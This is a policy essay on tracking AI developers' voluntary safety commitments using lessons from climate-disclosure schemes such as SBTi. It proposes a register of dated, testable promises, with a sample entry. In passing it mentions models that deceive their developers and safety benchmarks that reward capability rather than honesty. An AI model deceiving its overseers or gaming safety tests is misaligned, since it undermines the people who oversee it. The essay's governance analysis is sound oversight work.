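Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups. *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), its draft guidance, applies the structure of sustainability reports to AI. It sorts what companies should report into governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets, but lets each company choose its own metrics. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures used nearly the same headings, and Bingler and colleagues found that companies that supported it became vaguer about their climate commitments. Good headings probably won't be enough to get AI companies to make checkable commitments either.

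The investment adviser Dan Firger makes the most direct comparison in ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors*. His firm interviewed dozens of people who built the main climate initiatives for investors. He credits their successes to government sponsorship, simple messages and a gradual introduction, and blames some of their failures on overlapping schemes and on frameworks that expanded beyond financial risk. Firger sells advice on this subject, so he has a reason to stress the parallels. But he points out that AI has no accepted metric like greenhouse gas emissions.

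Others see the climate record mainly as a warning. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, notes that voluntary commitments often achieved little on climate and suggests they may be inadequate for AI too. Perlo (2025) worries in *After Paris* that AI summits will repeat the slow progress of the UN climate conferences, which took 21 years to produce the Paris Agreement.

None of these writers goes through the climate system part by part, and the verdicts on each part that follow are not theirs.

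### A common unit and an outside benchmark

A tonne of carbon dioxide from Ashby's furnaces warms the planet as much as a tonne from anyone else's. SBTi can therefore apply a rule such as cutting emissions by 4.2% a year to thousands of companies, and anyone with the data can work out how far a company fell short. Nobody knows how to express different AI risks in a common unit like this. For example, one model might help a terrorist make a pathogen, while another might deceive its developer.

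A computing power threshold is a sensible way to decide which AI developers to check, much as SBTi uses turnover to decide which companies face its stricter rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require rigorous oversight of AI development above such a threshold. But computing power doesn't measure danger, since two models trained with the same amount can have very different safeguards.

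*Safetywashing* (2024) warns that developers can present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety by reporting scores on safety tests that rise with capability. For example, a model might do better on a test of truthful answers because it can recall more facts, while remaining just as likely to deceive.

Scores from outside raters don't give AI safety a common unit of measurement either. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta's safety framework 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The raters disagree mainly because they judge different things. Climate raters disagree for the same reason, but readers confused by their grades can still look up a company's emissions in tonnes.

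SBTi also takes its emissions reduction rates from scientific scenarios rather than from companies, whereas AI developers mostly set their own thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the developers' association, acknowledges that setting and evaluating thresholds for biological risks can be challenging. Biological risk is probably one of the easier areas, because biosafety experts outside the industry can help, while no comparable profession has long experience with models that deceive people.

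The UN set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to review the evidence on climate change. AI researchers have had less reason than climate scientists to seek consensus because little depended on it, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants liked the idea of a similar body for AI that would combine the results of independent risk models. They also warned that governments had pressed the IPCC to keep its estimates conservative, and that AI developers would have strong commercial reasons to press such a body in the same way.

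Even the climate benchmark is less scientific than its name suggests. In *Science-based targets miss the mark*, Reisinger, Cowie and colleagues (2024) object that such targets often reduce complex findings to simple numbers and require too little of the richest countries and companies. Scientists can estimate how much warming a given total of emissions will cause, but how much of that total Ashby may emit is a matter of judgement. An AI benchmark would involve similar judgements, and it would be more credible if someone other than the developers made them.

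### Deadlines and a public register

The Seoul commitments gave AI companies one good deadline, for publishing a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, still hadn't published one nine months after the deadline. SBTi would list such a company as "Commitment Removed" on its register. AI has trackers but no official register with statuses, so anyone checking on a particular company has to find a watchdog's list, which may be out of date.

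A register of this kind would be cheap to run, since it would start with 20 companies and use public documents. Most of the other promises are harder to track because they have no date. Ashby's target falls due in 2030 regardless of what happens before then, but a promise not to release a dangerous model takes effect only if a model turns out to be dangerous, and outsiders may never hear about the test that showed it.

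### Inside access, fees and buyers

SBTi and CDP rely mostly on what companies tell them, with some help from auditors. That is tolerable for Scopes 1 and 2, where an auditor can compare the figures with gas and electricity bills. AI trackers need inside access more than climate trackers do, but according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside assessments of AI use only public information. When assessors see more, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes audits with deep but secure access to internal data. METR's recent work inside Anthropic comes closer to this than anything SBTi does, so at that one company, AI tracking has better access than climate tracking.

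An AI validator would do better not to copy SBTi's practice of charging applicants. SBTi has so many applicants that it can afford to reject Ashby. If ten developers shared the cost of an AI validator equally, failing one of them would put a tenth of its income at risk. The developers could instead pay a fixed levy whatever the verdict, or a government or foundation could pay. Conflicts of interest would remain even without fees, because so few people have the right expertise. For example, Stelling and colleagues scored the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and disclose in a footnote that SaferAI helped write it.

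Large buyers might be able to demand safety commitments, as a supermarket can demand a validated target from Ashby. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, want purchasers, insurers, auditors and investors to press AI companies. They point to the American military, whose $916 billion annual budget gives it great influence over its suppliers' standards. They also report that, to keep up sales, some AI providers have offered customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover their losses. Customers evidently have some leverage, but to use it on safety they would need standard disclosures, because an insurer can't easily price a risk that every company describes differently.

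However, buyers care most about harm to themselves. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes has good reason to ask about errors and data leaks, but it gains little from safeguards that stop people using the model to make pathogens. Unlike Ashby's supermarket, the hospital also has no target of its own that a supplier's promise could count towards. Shareholders may have a broader interest. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that the largest funds have trillions at stake in frontier AI and also own shares in nearly every large company, so an accident at one developer could hurt many of their other investments.

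### A few developers with real secrets

In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate practitioner suggests that AI may be more tractable than climate change because it has a handful of leading developers rather than billions of emitters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues instead that AI involves more diverse actors. Both can be right, because very few companies build the most capable models but many use them. The number of developers matters more for tracking safety frameworks.

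There are so few leading AI developers that a tracker could cover all of them with the close reading that NewClimate Institute can manage for only 20 to 25 companies at a time. But researchers couldn't confidently use difference-in-differences on a dozen companies. A voluntary scheme would also depend heavily on its largest members. SBTi can continue without Swiss Re, but an AI scheme would be nearly worthless without the three leading developers, which would give those three a lot of power over its rules. A tracker that works from public documents avoids this problem because developers don't have to join.

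Secrecy is harder to deal with in AI safety than in climate tracking. A company may want to hide what it pays for steel, but its steel prices and gas bills could not be used to hurt thousands of people. Details of how a developer protects its model weights, or of which prompts almost got a model to explain how to make a weapon, could help someone do serious damage.

This justifies withholding some facts but not others. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that developers publish a governance map and a register of decisions, which would contain "governance information rather than capability information". For example, a developer could announce that its safety committee approved a release on 3 May over the objections of two members. Competitors would learn almost nothing from this about how to build the model. For facts that must stay secret, Moreira Tomei and colleagues see audits as a middle way, since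 an auditor can examine the details and publish only a conclusion.

Developers may also be more willing to report problems to a neutral body than to a regulator. Participants in the risk modelling workshop cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began because companies were reluctant to share safety data directly with regulators.

### Sudden harm and fast-changing models

A company that emits 95,000 tonnes against a target of 80,000 does some extra harm, but it could in principle pay to remove the extra 15,000 tonnes. A developer might not be able to undo the release of a dangerous model, especially if others have already copied it. *Four lessons from energy and climate policy for governing artificial intelligence*, an essay in *Resources* magazine, contrasts the greatest climate risks, which lie decades or centuries ahead, with AI catastrophes that some experts think could happen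 within several years. It concludes that legislators, not executives, should set the rules for releasing dangerous models.

SBTi's check on results would therefore come too late for AI. SBTi will compare a company's emissions with its target after the five years are over, but an AI developer's safeguards need checking before release. The best-efforts basis is also a poor fit for AI. It seems fair to let Ashby stay in the scheme if its grid connection is late, but a developer that tried hard to make a dangerous model safe and failed still shouldn't release it.

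The contrast with climate can be exaggerated, though. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes how many people came to see 1.5°C as a cliff edge, although scientists had described many separate thresholds. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain hastily that all was not lost. It suggests that AI probably has no clear point of that kind either. A tracker could allow for this by recording how close each model came to a threshold, as well as whether the model crossed it.

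The standards would also have to change much faster. SBTi gave companies almost 20 months to move to Version 2.0. New AI models ship in months, as Firger notes, so a threshold could be out of date before such a transition ended. The Seoul commitments, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, already let signatories' approaches evolve because the science is still developing.

Outsiders would still have trouble telling a necessary update from a retreat, especially as developers revise their commitments unilaterally, a practice that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises. As a partial solution, *AI Certification* proposes basing certification on governance criteria that will stay useful as the technology changes. For example, a requirement that an outside evaluator see the test results before release would still make sense after the tests had changed.

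Whoever checks AI safety commitments would also need supervision. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, recommends removing certification bodies that perform poorly. It notes that scandals helped bring about reform in the sustainability sector and urges AI governance to act before it has similar scandals.

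### Specific acts instead of one score

Some climate researchers already doubt that their common unit is enough. NewClimate Institute proposes transition-specific alignment targets, which measure a company's progress on the main changes its industry has to make. A carmaker could set targets for the zero-emission share of its vehicle sales and the near-zero-emission share of its steel. A fashion company could set targets for electrifying its suppliers' factories and running them on renewable power.

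Such targets would avoid some of the accounting problems caused by electricity certificates and spending-based estimates. They would also be fairer to newcomers than targets for total emissions, because a fast-growing maker of electric cars will emit more each year even as it takes customers from makers of petrol cars.

NewClimate Institute found that five or fewer indicators could often cover a large majority of Scope 3 emissions for car, technology, fashion and food companies. It wants companies to use these indicators alongside emissions targets. It acknowledges that data may be missing, that some companies span several industries, and that people would first have to agree on what counts as "near-zero emission steel". Version 2.0 of SBTi's standard now allows roughly this kind of target for Scope 3, as one option among several.

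The idea suits AI even better, because AI has no total to use instead. Suppose a developer keeps nine of ten promises but breaks the tenth, which was not to release a model that failed its safety tests. A score of 90% would hide the only result most readers would care about. A tracker could instead list a few specific acts for each major risk, such as testing before release or letting an outside evaluator see the results, and report on each separately.

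Judging AI developers by their actions has a drawback, because it is harder to know whether those actions reduce harm. A model may still be dangerous after its developer has run every promised test, because the tests may have missed something, so linking the tests to safety takes expert judgement. When a carmaker stops selling petrol cars, by contrast, physics makes it certain that its customers' exhaust emissions will fall as old cars leave the road. Developers would also prefer to be judged on easy actions, so outsiders should choose which actions to track.

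### A register entry for one promise

In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework contained a fairly specific promise, quoted in *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025): "When alert thresholds are reached, the response plan will be reviewed and approved". An alert threshold is a test result that warns that a model may be close to a dangerous capability. The reviewers were to be "appropriate corporate governance bodies", and the company gave three of its internal councils as examples.

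The 2025 wording, which may have changed since, set no time limit and didn't commit the company to a particular council. To make the promise testable, a tracker would have to add a time limit and name a council, ideally with the company's agreement. The entry below, including its 30-day limit, is invented for illustration.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Testable wording | If a test result reaches an alert threshold, the AGI Safety Council will approve a written response plan within 30 days and before any release of the model |
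| Evidence | The dates of the test result and the approval, and confirmation from an outside evaluator who has seen the result, the plan and the council's minutes |
| Deadline | 30 days after the result, or the release date if that comes first |
| Regular statement | Every three months, the company states whether any model has reached a threshold |

The regular statement is needed because the promise has no fixed date. Without it, an empty entry could mean that no model had reached a threshold, or that one had and the company hadn't disclosed it. A company that published a statement every quarter would have to lie to hide a result. Anthropic could include such a statement in the recurring risk reports it already publishes, which it introduced in version 3.0 of its policy, according to *The Voluntary Brake*.

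| Status | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Not triggered, confirmed | The company reports no result at a threshold, and the evaluator agrees |
| Not triggered, unconfirmed | The company reports no such result, but no outsider has seen the tests |
| No statement | The company misses a quarterly statement |
| Due | A result reaches a threshold and the deadline hasn't passed |
| Reported as kept | The company says the council approved a plan in time, but the evaluator hasn't confirmed it |
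| Kept | The evaluator confirms that the council approved a plan in time |
| Broken | The deadline passes, or the company releases the model, without an approved plan |
| Reworded | The company changes the promise; the old text stays on the register with the date and the company's reasons |

Suppose a model reaches a threshold on 1 March 2027. The entry changes to "Due", with a deadline of 31 March. If the council approves a plan on 20 March and the evaluator sees the minutes, the entry changes to "Kept". If the company releases the model on 15 March without an approved plan, the entry changes to "Broken" that day. A late approval would not remove that mark, but the tracker could note it. The "Reworded" status is meant to expose quiet changes like HSBC's.

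Parts of the original promise would remain untestable even with this entry. Minutes can show that a council met and approved a plan, but not that its members reviewed it carefully. The evaluator can confirm that a result was below the threshold, but the company chose the threshold and might have set it so high that no model would reach it. The test might also have been too easy to reveal what the model can do. Nobody can be sure that the response plan would work until someone needs it. SBTi's examiners leave the same gap when they check a company's transition plan.

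The promise also leaves out what happens if the council rejects the plan. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists conditions for halting development as a separate element of these frameworks. An entry for a promise to halt development would need the same fields, plus fields for which training runs must stop and who can restart them.

### Does the analogy mislead?

The comparison may do more harm than good. Climate tracking works, so far as it does, because tonnes of emissions link a company's actions to the damage they cause. An AI scheme that copied the register and the statuses without a similar unit could look just as rigorous without measuring anything that matters. Customers and politicians might take "Kept" to mean "safe" and worry less about models that nobody knows how to assess.

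Climate campaigners also had decades to improve weak schemes and a strong scientific consensus to appeal to, advantages that AI safety campaigners lack. *Notes from the other existential risk* adds that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, whereas AI's large benefits make restraint much harder to argue for. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a success, but that treaty depended partly on identifiable alternative technologies. Ashby can replace a gas furnace with an electric one, but an AI developer can't simply switch to an equally capable model that everyone knows to be safe. Anyone persuaded by these points may prefer binding laws and worry that a respectable voluntary register would give politicians an excuse to delay them.

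These are strong objections to an overall safety score or an SBTi-style seal of approval for AI. They are weaker against a register of specific promises, because checking whether a council approved a plan by 31 March doesn't require a common unit. The register would need status labels that don't overstate what was checked, so "Kept" is better than "Validated".

A register could also help regulators and auditors apply the laws. Regulators in California have to decide what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework, and auditors in Illinois may face a similar question. Both would find it easier to judge whether a developer kept a promise if it gave a date, named a council and listed the evidence than if it referred to "appropriate" bodies. Three states passed laws while the voluntary frameworks were in place, and those laws build on the frameworks, though it is reasonable to fear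 that voluntary schemes delay legislation.

The reply doesn't work for the thresholds themselves. If developers set them too high, a register could show that every promise had been kept up to the release of a model that caused a disaster. Preventing that would take outside experts who can say where the thresholds should be, and those experts don't yet have a body like the IPCC to support them.
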